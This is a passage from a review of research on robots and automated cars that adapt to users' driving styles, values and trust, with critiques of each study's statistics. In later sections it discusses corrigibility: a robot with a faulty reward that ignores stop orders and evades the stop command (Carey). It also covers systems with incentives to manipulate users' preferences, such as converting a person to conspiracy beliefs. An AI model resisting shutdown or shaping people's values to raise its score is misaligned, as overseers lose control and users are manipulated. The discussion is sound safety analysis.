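In the Michigan search game, adaptation raised trust only when the robot started without data about its users. Other researchers have adapted cars, robot arms and software assistants to their users, mostly by copying the user's behaviour, continuing to train on the user's data, adjusting how an arm moved or letting the user decide who leads. Few of these machines adopted a user's reward weights, so their effects on trust are only indirect evidence about value alignment. They also show how a machine can disappoint a user even when it fits them closely.

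### Cars that copy their drivers

Automated driving involves much the same trade-off as the search task, since a driver who leaves a long gap to the car ahead gives up time for safety. The obvious way to personalise a car is to record how its owner drives and have it drive the same way.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers through four situations from the route, repeating each in four different cars. One car replayed the participant's own driving, one replayed another participant's, and the other two drove aggressively and defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants would not recognise their own driving. They then scored each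 drive for defensiveness, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at a junction.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one situation. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treats about 60 ratings from 15 students as if they were independent. The cars on offer also affected the result. In two situations the defensive car was more cautious than most of the students, in some respects by a wide margin, so a student who wanted slightly more caution had to choose a much more cautious car. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change on the expressway, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car but still preferred it, so the average choice there was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Basu and colleagues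 asked about comfort, safety and everyday use, but not about trust.

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) measured trust. Its system summarises a person's driving style in three numbers, which a neural network uses to predict the person's speed, following distance and lane changes. Ordinary controllers then steer the car within safety limits. The researchers also trained the network to predict each driver's score, from 11 to 55, on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. They could then shift a copy of someone's style 15 points up or down while leaving other habits, such as the time spent in the left lane, much the same.

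They trained the network on 30 people and tested it on another 24 in a moving simulator. Its copies of people's driving matched their speed with 94% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. Even so, more than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious version to the copy. Conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more than the copy (conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.62 with how much more people trusted the copy). People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more.

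Schrum and colleagues call these correlations exploratory, and they tested many of them with only 24 people. They report a correlation of 0.16 between trust and perceived similarity to one's own driving, with a p-value of 0.001. These printed figures are doubtful, because a correlation of that size across 96 ratings should have a p-value of about 0.12. All four versions of the car also started from the participant's own style, so the results cannot show whether people trust a personalised car more than one that drives the same way for everybody.

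### A standard car against a copy

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. Participants steered along a winding five-kilometre country road in a simulator while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded the steering and later drove each person along the same road in four ways, in clear weather and in rain.

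One drive replayed the participant's own steering. The other three used settings that were the same for every participant and came from an earlier study of people driving on real roads. The passive style accelerated gently and moved aside early for oncoming trucks. The "rail" style kept to the middle of the lane, and the sportive style cut corners. After each drive, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 and the other items on a scale up to 10.

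| Driving style | Trust | Relaxation | Comfort | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 8.62 | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Rail | 3.89 | 7.79 | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay of own steering | 3.55 | 7.05 | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sportive | 3.04 | 5.60 | 5.80 | 5.73 |

People trusted the passive car, whose designers knew nothing about them individually, significantly more than the car that copied their own driving (p = 0.009). They did trust the copy more than the sportive car. As in the first Michigan experiment, personalisation gave no benefit over a sensible setting based on other people's data, and in this study it did worse.

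Part of the copy's disadvantage probably came from the person's own steering errors. A replay reproduces every wobble and late correction, while the controllers for the other three styles steer more smoothly. A fairer test would have the copy follow the person's preferred line through each curve without those errors.

*The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* also found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted a careful automated car more than an aggressive one. Aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive car more than careful drivers did, so a person's own style affected their trust. But the two groups trusted the careful car equally, which makes it the safer choice for a designer who has to pick one style for everyone.

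### Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. This could reflect a difference in priorities, if people mind the danger more when someone else is driving, or a difference in beliefs, if they trust their own reactions more than the car's. As in the search task, people's choices alone may not show which explanation is right.

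Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Suppose a car infers from someone's driving that they put a weight of 0.5 on safety. If that person would want a weight of 0.7 as a passenger, the car has learned the wrong weight, even if 0.5 accurately describes their driving. Inverse reinforcement learning can discount mistakes, though. With a suitable rationality coefficient, it treats an occasional late correction as a mistake, whereas replaying the person's driving would repeat it.

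People are also poor judges of how they drive. In each of the four situations, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. In defensiveness, the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the style students thought was theirs, but the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant complained about a copy of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

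Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the ratings could also mean that people first decide which ride they like and then assume it resembles their own driving. Either way, a designer who relies on recordings of someone's driving will often build a car whose driving style that person neither prefers nor recognises as their own.

Designers can learn how people want a machine to act by letting them adjust it directly. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) cites earlier findings that people settle on stable preferences when they have an intuitive interface for setting a car's driving style.

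A robot and a person can also swap roles. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes cross-training, in which they first practise a task in their normal roles, and the robot observes the person to learn what they are likely to do. They then switch roles, and the robot infers its reward function from the person's demonstration of what it should do, so it doesn't have to assume that people want it to behave as they do. The paper reports that cross-training led to more fluent teamwork.

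### Preferences that depend on trust

A car could also adjust its driving style continuously to suit its user's trust and preferences, as Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022) propose in *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*. To detect these preferences without asking, Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, used the gaze, grip, pedal use and physiological signals of 36 people in a simulator to identify the style each preferred. They were concerned that people take over more often or switch the automation off when they dislike how their car drives.

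A car that adapts to a person's preferred driving style has to keep adapting, because that preference varies with trust. Lee, Dong and colleagues, in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, found that people with higher trust in automated vehicles favoured more aggressive driving and tried to take over less often. Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, also found that trust was important in predicting both preferred style and takeovers.

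These are associations, but they fit the idea that passengers want caution partly because they doubt the car. If that is right, a cautious car that earns trust will gradually become too cautious for its passenger. It should then drive a little faster, and slow down again if the passenger's trust falls. The Michigan robot's learning model assumes a fixed health weight, so it doesn't allow for preferences that change with trust.

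### An assistant that kept training on its user

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result for personalisation. Nineteen people worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which they had to do four jobs at once: keep a crosshair on a moving target, watch gauges and warning lights, manage fuel levels and answer radio calls. A software agent could take over one job at a time, and it chose which one and when.

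The researchers compared three agents. A rule-based agent stepped in when sensor data suggested the person was overloaded. A general agent had learned from recordings of nine earlier participants, including their heart rate and breathing. The fine-tuned agent started as a copy of the general one and continued training on data from the current user's session.

This tuning changed the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, but did not fit its reward function to the user's priorities. The researchers had already chosen the reward, which gave points for good performance in the four jobs and penalties for poor performance, for automating a job and for leaving the person idle. The fine-tuned agent is closer to the Michigan non-adaptive learner than to the adaptive one, because it used data about the person to pursue goals that the researchers had set.

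| Measure | Rule-based | General | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the session (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Effort during the session (1 to 5, lower is easier) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Smooth teamwork during the session (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| "I trust the AI", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "The AI works reliably", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
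| Fluent teamwork, afterwards (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.20 |
| Workload, afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Failures in radio calls | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Failures in monitoring | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |

During the session, people rated the fine-tuned agent worse than the general one on trust, effort and teamwork. In questionnaires at the end, they trusted both agents about equally, and found the fine-tuned agent more reliable and teamwork with it more fluent. Singh and colleagues conclude that the general agent consistently did better on all three measures, but only the higher workload with the fine-tuned agent appears in both sets of ratings.

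The groups were also very small. Everyone worked with the rule-based agent but only one of the other two, and the questionnaire averages imply that nine people had the general agent and ten had the fine-tuned one. A rough test of the 9.4-point difference in workload gives a p-value of about 0.1. Because the two groups contained different people, a few habitual sceptics could account for the difference in trust. Bhat and colleagues avoided this problem by having every student work with all three robots.

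Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent that changes during the work becomes harder to predict. Bhat and colleagues offered the same explanation for the lower reliance intentions in their first experiment. The questionnaire results give this explanation mixed support. People agreed slightly more that the fine-tuned agent "reacts unpredictably" (3.5 against 3.2), but they found it easier to tell what it would do next (3.9 against 4.4, where higher means more difficult).

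### Predicting trust from body language

Personalisation usually requires ratings or choices from the user. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these with body language in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*. Fourteen people each held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which was presented as a hazardous chemical. Each person did this 16 times, and between pourings an algorithm varied how long the arm took to reach them, how far it stayed from their body and how high it rose. After each new motion, the person said whether they trusted it more than their favourite so far.

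This procedure already fits the robot to its user through repeated comparisons. The researchers then trained a model to predict the user's answers from how the person and the arm moved, so that a future robot would not need to ask. The most useful signals were the delay between the robot's movement and the person's, and how much attention the person paid to the task. People who looked at the task less usually preferred the new motion, which may be a sign of confidence, but one participant showed the opposite pattern. Smoother movement did not reliably increase trust.

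The best model predicted the preferred motion correctly 84% of the time, but that figure is probably too high. The 14 people made only 210 comparisons, so the researchers added 630 artificial ones with randomly drawn values and labelled each according to its five nearest real examples. They appear to have done this before setting aside data for testing. If so, most of the test examples were artificial, and their labels came partly from real examples that the model had trained on. The training and test sets also included data from the same people, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work for someone new.

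The model also only predicts which of two motions a person trusts more, whereas a planner like the one in the search task needs an estimate of how much the person trusts each motion. Campagna and colleagues propose a continuous trust score that a robot could use to adjust its behaviour during the task, but they have not yet tested a robot that does this.

### Machines that express a person's values

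In Mehrotra and colleagues' hostage scenario, all five agents gave the same factual advice, to take protective gear because of traces of gunpowder, and differed only in the values they expressed. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest for both similarity and trust. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values. Perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust.

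Participants may have felt similar to an agent because they already trusted it, just as Basu's students thought that the ride they liked was their own. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that their agents seemed less similar than intended because the questionnaire was too general. It might have shown that a person cares most about self-direction and universalism, but those values matter much less than security in a hostage rescue. A slider between health and time avoids this problem because it measures only preferences about the task.

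*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) found the same pattern between pairs of language-model agents, which tended to rate each other as more trustworthy when their assigned values were similar. This result can't establish that people would respond the same way.

A machine can also gain trust by resembling people in general. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) trained agents on recordings of human players of the video game *Seaquest*, and a robot on human demonstrations of a wire-loop task. None of these machines copied the person rating it, but the game agents trained on expert play still earned more trust than the others, and trust only partly followed the ratings of performance. To show that personalisation itself helps, researchers therefore need to compare a copy of the user with a copy of somebody else. Basu and colleagues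 included a car that copied somebody else's driving, but mainly to disguise the car that copied the participant's.

### Who should lead?

Some people like to give a robot instructions, and others would rather receive them. Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, built a robot that estimates this preference while working with someone. Each of 48 people had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of coloured blocks and then had to reproduce it with the robot's help. Either partner could choose a block to fetch or assign one to the other. The robot gave more of the planning to people who wanted to lead, but took it back if they made too many mistakes.

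The researchers conclude that the robot improved team performance and that people viewed it positively. The study can't show that the adaptation caused either result, because everyone worked with the same adaptive robot. The researchers compared working with the robot to working alone, which people always did first, as practice and without the threat of a fine for mistakes. They had therefore already learned the task when the robot joined in. In an earlier experiment that compared strategies, the group found that a robot that balanced the person's preferences against its own plan could improve team performance without making people think less of the collaboration. A companion paper, *To Lead or to Follow?* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Smith and Dautenhahn, 2025), covers the robot's planning.

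Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite an experiment on warehouse picking in which teams were more productive when the person led and more accurate when the robot did. Workers don't always want to lead, however. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) cites research on manufacturing with schedules fixed in advance, where people preferred a robot that took the lead and gave them instructions. In that setting, workers may not need a robot that keeps adjusting to them.

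The paper's own experiment involved less predictable work. The robot predicted a person's next action from their movements and adjusted its plan to fit. The team's measured performance and people's ratings of it both improved, even though the predictions were often imperfect. The robot was adapting to what the person was doing, which can save time even if the robot and the person already have the same priorities.

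### Robots that try to change the person's mind

A robot that knows a better way to do a task can also try to persuade the person to use it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot who must turn a table to carry it out of a room. The robot should face the door so that its camera can see the exit, but an inexperienced partner may turn the table the other way. The planner represents each person by their adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that they switch to the robot's way after a disagreement.

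If that probability stays the same, a person disagrees with the robot $1/\alpha$ times on average before switching. Suppose that each disagreement costs the team $c$ points and the better way is worth $G$ points more. Insisting then pays on average when

$$G > \frac{c}{\alpha}$$

If a disagreement loses 1 point and the better way gains 5, the robot should insist with anyone whose adaptability is above 0.2 and give in to everyone else. The robot doesn't know a new partner's adaptability, so it has to estimate it from their first few reactions. Telling partners what to do can reduce the points lost to disagreements, because most people in the experiment adapted as soon as the robot did this.

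*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) compared three versions of a robot with 51 people, who shared control of it with its software. The first version always moved towards the best goal, and the second always helped the person reach the goal they preferred. The third kept moving towards the best goal with adaptable people and followed everyone else's preferences. It performed the task significantly better than the second version, and people still trusted it highly.

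Not every preference should be treated as a reward weight. The person turning the table has the same goal as the robot, to get it through the door, and disagrees only about the method. A person in the search task who accepts more injuries to save time may disagree with the robot about what matters, and better information may not change that. A person's adaptability may also vary during a task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) therefore proposes a measure of stubbornness that changes over time, so that a robot carrying an object with someone can tell when to let them lead.

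### Changes to the reward function and other changes

The cross-training robot is the most similar of these machines to the Michigan adaptive learner, because it infers a reward function from its user. The shared-control robot sometimes adopts its user's goal. The others keep their designers' objectives or have no explicit reward function. They adapt a driving style, a policy, a motion, a way of speaking or a division of labour to the user.

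| Experiment | What the machine fitted to the person | Does it adopt the person's reward or goal? | Trust | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* | The goal, if the person would not switch | Sometimes | High | Better than when the robot always followed the person's preference |
| Basu and colleagues | Driving style, by replay | No | No measure; people preferred a more defensive car on average | No measure |
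| Schrum and colleagues | Driving style, copied and then shifted | No | Varied with personality; no standard car for comparison | No comparison between cars |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Steering, by replay | No | Lower than in a passive standard car | No measure |
| Singh and colleagues | Policy, by further training | No | Lower during the session, about equal afterwards | Better in radio calls, worse in monitoring |
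| Campagna and colleagues | Speed, distance and height of an arm's motion | No | People chose the motion they trusted more; no test of an arm that adapts by body language | No measure |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Values expressed in advice | No | Higher when people saw the agent as similar | No measure |
| Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues | Who leads | No | Positive views; no robot without adaptation for comparison | Better than alone, but after practice |
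| *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* | The robot's plan, given the person's next move | No | People rated the team's performance higher | Better |

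## What if the person's values are mistaken or change?

A robot that adopts a person's reward weights also adopts any mistakes in them. A soldier in the search task may choose badly, or may want different things at the end of the task than at the start. The robot's advice may also change what the soldier wants. A risk that one soldier accepts may injure another.

### Following orders or following preferences

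*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) separates what people want from what they tell a robot to do. In its model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both are working for the same reward, but only the person knows the weights in the reward function. The person also sometimes gives a bad order. One robot obeys every order, while the other treats orders as evidence about the weights and takes the action it estimates is best.

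An obedient robot can never do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the mean of a correct belief about the person's values does at least as well on average, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. This is because the second robot can also obey, and departs from an order only when it expects another action to be better.

The search task has no orders, but its numbers can be used to estimate the size of the effect. At a reading of 0.1, a person with a health weight of 0.8 expects to lose 0.8 points by going in unprotected and 2 points by waiting for protection. With a rationality coefficient of 1, they would still order protection 23% of the time. A robot that obeyed would lose them about 0.28 points per site on average, compared with a robot that knew their weight and always went in unprotected. The gain from learning the weight is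 eventually larger with more erratic people, but it takes longer to achieve because their orders are noisier evidence.

This protects people from their slips, but it doesn't help when their priorities are mistaken. If a soldier really does have a health weight of 0.2 and the commander wants everyone back unhurt, a robot that estimates the weight correctly will pursue the soldier's priorities more consistently than the soldier would. Bhat and colleagues raise this doubt about personal values in a team, and inferring those values more accurately doesn't resolve it.

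*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* reports that when a robot made the wrong assumption about its partner's attitude to risk, the team earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with people. A robot therefore needs an accurate model of its partner's priorities, even when there is good reason not to adopt them.

### When the estimate is wrong

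The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose list of goals was too short or too long. A robot with missing goals disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant goals made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. They conclude that designers should prefer the longer list and that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience.

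The recommending robot accounts for only two values, health and time. Suppose a soldier sends for the armoured robot because there may be civilians in the house. The recommending robot can only attribute this choice to fear of injury, so it will recommend the armoured robot at the next empty house, where it isn't needed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing goals. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. If they often would not, its list of goals is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. In the search task, this check would never detect a missing goal, because a health weight near 1 can explain any choice to wait and a weight near 0 can explain any choice to go in.

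Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the error may be in the robot's own code. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward formula. In half of those cases, it heads for an outcome worth −50 and ignores an order to stop, because carrying on scores higher under its faulty formula. That 5% chance lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5 points. The game never yields more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes it worth playing. Hard-coding the robot to stop on command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the places where the stop command works.

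*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops the idea of a separate rule by ranking safety goals above the task reward. The robot uses the task reward only to choose among the actions that the safety goals allow. The soldier in the search task can already override the robot, because it can only advise. A robot arm or a car would need an override built in.

A robot can also warn a person who seems about to make a mistake. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates a robot that can comply with a risky command, refuse it with or without an explanation, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. Forbidding compliance at high risk eliminated unsafe obedience, and explaining refusals helped sustain trust. The simulation calculates trust with a formula that the researchers fitted to people's ratings of written scenarios, so no participant experienced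 the robot's refusals firsthand. In those ratings, people trusted a robot most when it refused and offered an alternative.

### How much trust is enough?

Kuzmenko and Shvai penalise their robot when trust moves too far from a target in either direction, because people can also trust a robot too much. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. When trust is higher than that, people rely on the robot in situations it can't handle.

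A robot that adopts a person's weights can raise that person's trust without becoming more capable. In the search task, the robot and the soldier both rely on the drone's scan. If the scan misses a gunman, a well-aligned robot and the soldier will wrongly agree to go in. The Michigan experiments measured whether trust rose, but not whether it was warranted.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for sufficient trust instead of the most trust. They call this "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough. During a mission, the team would keep estimating how much trust people have in each robot and compare that with how much the current task needs. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or a person can take more control so that the task needs less of it. If trust is too high, the robot should warn people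 about its limits. (A warning is a more honest way to lower trust than the deliberate failures that Chen and colleagues simulated with their robot arm.)

In the trust-behaviour model from the search task, the amount of trust the robot needs can vary widely with the reading. Suppose the team wants a person with a health weight of 0.8 to take the better option at least 95% of the time, and the robot always recommends it. At a reading of 0.1, the person would choose that option only 77% of the time without advice, so their trust has to be at least 0.78. At a reading of 0.9, they would choose it more than 99% of the time without advice, so the robot needs no trust. Raising trust from 0.8 to 0.95 would help the team very little and leave the person more exposed to the robot's errors.

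Webb and Hunt outline an untested system. The hardest part is measuring trust without interrupting people. In an experiment they describe, 22 participants each worked with two mobile robots, and the researchers deliberately cut communication with the robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This result is promising, but it is limited evidence for letting a system decide automatically who should be in control.

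A robot can hand control back to a person without damaging their trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a robot that collects objects and can ask its supervisor for help. They estimate that asking for help with complex tasks can increase the supervisor's trust.

### Priorities that shift during a mission

The Michigan robot treats the weight a person gives to health as fixed. But people may take more risks when very little time is left, according to the University of Michigan press release, and Bhat says the next step is to drop the assumption. Until then, the robot's estimate will lag behind when a person's values change, and the lag will be greater the more evidence the robot has already collected.

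Suppose a robot considers only two health weights, 0.4 and 0.8, and treats them as equally likely at first. Every site has a threat level of 0.7, trust stays at 0.5, and the rationality coefficient is 1. For 20 sites the soldier has a weight of 0.8 and follows the robot's advice to wait for protection. Then time runs short and the weight drops to 0.4. The soldier now wants to go in unprotected, but at this level of trust still follows the advice about half the time. Suppose the soldier alternates between rejecting and following the advice, starting with a rejection.

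Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 1.9, and each rejection divides them by 36. After 20 acceptances the odds are about 370,000 to 1. The robot doesn't change its advice until the ninth site after the shift. By then the soldier, who is short of time, has lost a minute waiting four times for protection they didn't want.

A robot can avoid this by forgetting. Before each Bayesian update, it raises its old belief to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which flattens the belief towards equal odds:

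$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w, \text{advice}, t)\; b_i(w)^{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ it remembers everything. The last column shows the result if the soldier's weight is still 0.8 but they reject the advice once by mistake.

| $\lambda$ | Belief in 0.8 after 20 sites | Sites until the advice changes | Unwanted waits | Effect of one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.99999 | 9 | 4 | None |
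| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | The advice changes wrongly |

Slips are common enough to matter, since in this model a soldier whose weight stays at 0.8 has a 41% chance of making at least one in a 40-site mission.

Forgetting works worse when trust is high, because acceptances then carry little information. When trust and $\lambda$ are both 0.9, the robot forgets almost as fast as it learns. Its belief in 0.8 never rises above 0.73, however many times the soldier follows its advice, and a single slip is enough to reverse that advice.

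Other learning methods discount older data in similar ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps its learning steps the same size instead of shrinking them over time, which lets the estimate follow a changing reward. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, give recent data more weight and periodically adjust how much more, to match how fast each simulated user is adapting. But they apply this to how a user's body responds to an assistive device, and treat what the user wants as fixed.

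Some old evidence remains useful after a person's goal changes. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot that works out which past actions are still relevant. It tracks several subsets of the person's actions and checks whether each could belong to a known recipe. If none could, it infers that the person has switched dishes, and it favors keeping actions common to many recipes over those specific to a few. In simulations of 870 pairs of recipes, it identified the new dish sooner than a Bayesian method that relied on recent actions. In the test with a real robot, the only human partner was one of the researchers. The method also requires actions that clearly rule out the old goal. Reaching for chocolate rules out a salad, but a soldier who skips protection once may still have the same values as before.

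In the search task, the robot can see the clock, so it doesn't have to wait for rejections. It could learn how a person's weight depends on the time left, much as the Michigan group's 2025 simulation let weights depend on the situation. The person's values may not even have changed. For a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 at a threat level of 0.7, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 5.6 points, while waiting normally loses 2. If every second counts three times as much near the deadline, waiting loses 6, and the soldier goes in with the same health weight. A robot that still counts the delay as 10 points before weighting will conclude that the soldier now cares less about injuries.

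### When the robot changes the person

If a person's priorities change, someone has to decide which ones the robot should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight answers and find serious flaws in all of them. Three of the eight resemble things the Michigan group already does. The group scores a mission by the weights the person set beforehand, uses an adaptive learner to try to serve the weights the person has at each site, and asks in a questionnaire after the mission how well it went.

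A system that evaluates outcomes by a person's earliest preferences can hold them to a view they would have outgrown. Using the person's current or final preferences instead gives the system an incentive to change those preferences. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in, and plans more than two steps ahead, will always convert him.

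The search task has a milder version of the same incentive. At a threat level of 0.7, the lowest expected loss for a person with a health weight of 0.6 is 4 points. A person with a weight of 0.95 loses only 0.5 by sending for protection, because they hardly mind the delay. If a robot could push someone from 0.6 to 0.95, its score by that person's own weights would improve, although the soldier would be no safer and the mission no faster. The Michigan robot can't plan this, because its model doesn't let advice affect the weight. It is an open question whether its advice affects real people's weights, but Bhat and colleagues could look for shifts in the slider settings they already have.

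Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system should influence a person only in ways that every version of that person would prefer to having no system at all. In some of their examples, including Bob's, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that a robot should instead model its influence on people and use it deliberately. They presented the idea at AAMAS, a conference on systems of several agents. The state in their model has two parts, $s_t = (e_t, p_t)$. The robot can observe the state of the task, $e_t$. It can't observe the person's internal state, $p_t$, which includes trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction, so it keeps a probability distribution over it and updates this from cues such as posture, facial expression and speech. The model also predicts how each action, including waiting,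 will change $p_t$. The reward is a pair of scores:

$$R(e,p,a) = \langle\, r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a) \,\rangle$$

The first score measures progress on the task, and the second measures the person's satisfaction. A robot that detects wavering trust might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some of the first score to raise the second. This proposal makes the person's satisfaction part of the goal, whereas the Michigan planner counts trust only for its effect on later choices.

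The evidence so far covers one small step of the argument. Students steered a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed, while others watched without knowing the instruction. The observers' ratings of competence correlated with the instruction at 0.69. People evidently notice how well a robot moves, but the study didn't test whether a robot can manage their trust or satisfaction over time.

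Tsoi and colleagues warn that a robot that can influence someone's state of mind for good can use the same means to manipulate them, a problem they call influential inseparability. They argue that robots influence people anyway, and that designers can limit this influence only if the model represents it. Possible safeguards include a cap on how fast the robot may change a person's trust and a penalty for reducing the person's autonomy.

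A weakness of the argument is that a planner that can predict its effect on people can also exploit it, as the simulated robot that benefited from distrust did. Rewarding satisfaction removes that incentive but may create one to keep people's expectations low. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends on how results compare with expectations, and that a robot might aim to exceed low ones. A cap on the speed of change would not stop a robot from causing the same change slowly. Tsoi and colleagues leave the design of formal safeguards to future work.

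### When other people bear the risk

In the Michigan game, the person who accepts a risk also loses the health points. In a real team, one soldier might decide whether to enter a building while another goes through the door. If the first has a health weight of 0.4 and the second 0.8, a robot aligned with the first will recommend going in at a threat level of 0.7, even though the soldier going in would have waited.

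Averaging the two weights doesn't solve this. At the average, 0.6, the robot recommends protection only when the threat level is above two thirds, so at a level of 0.5 it would send the team in. Sending them in saves 4 points by the first soldier's weights and loses 2 by the second's. Averaging lets the first soldier's time compensate for the second soldier's injury, regardless of who is in front.

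A team could instead use the health weight of whoever would be hurt, or limit how far the robot adapts. If a commander set a minimum health weight of 0.7, the robot would recommend protection at every reading above 0.43, no matter how impatient the soldier was, and would still adapt to anyone more cautious. Like the ranked safety goals, this limit puts a rule ahead of the learned preference. It also helps with accountability, because a named person chose it and can defend it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue more broadly in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that systems which learn values from behaviour also need to represent norms explicitly, so that they can coordinate with people and reason with them about morality.

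Webb and Hunt doubt that robots can take over interpreting values in dangerous work, and they leave that responsibility with people. They want the team to write down before a mission what each party is responsible for, including users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers, and when a robot must hand a decision back to a person. For example, if a robot watching a target building comes across a civilian who needs to get out, it should ask a person whether the surveillance or the civilian matters more. Teams that form in an emergency will have little time to write such a document, so Webb and Hunt suggest standard versions for fields such as the emergency services.

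An adaptive learner makes responsibility harder to assign because nobody chooses its weight directly. The designer chose the learning rule, and the commander allowed its use. The soldier only made a series of choices, some of which were slips or deference to the robot's advice. The robot can log its estimate at every site, so an investigator could find that it was using a health weight of 0.45 when someone got hurt. But a soldier who never saw that number can hardly be held responsible for it. If the robot displayed its estimate and asked the soldier to confirm or correct it before relying on it, someone could at least be held responsible for that decision.
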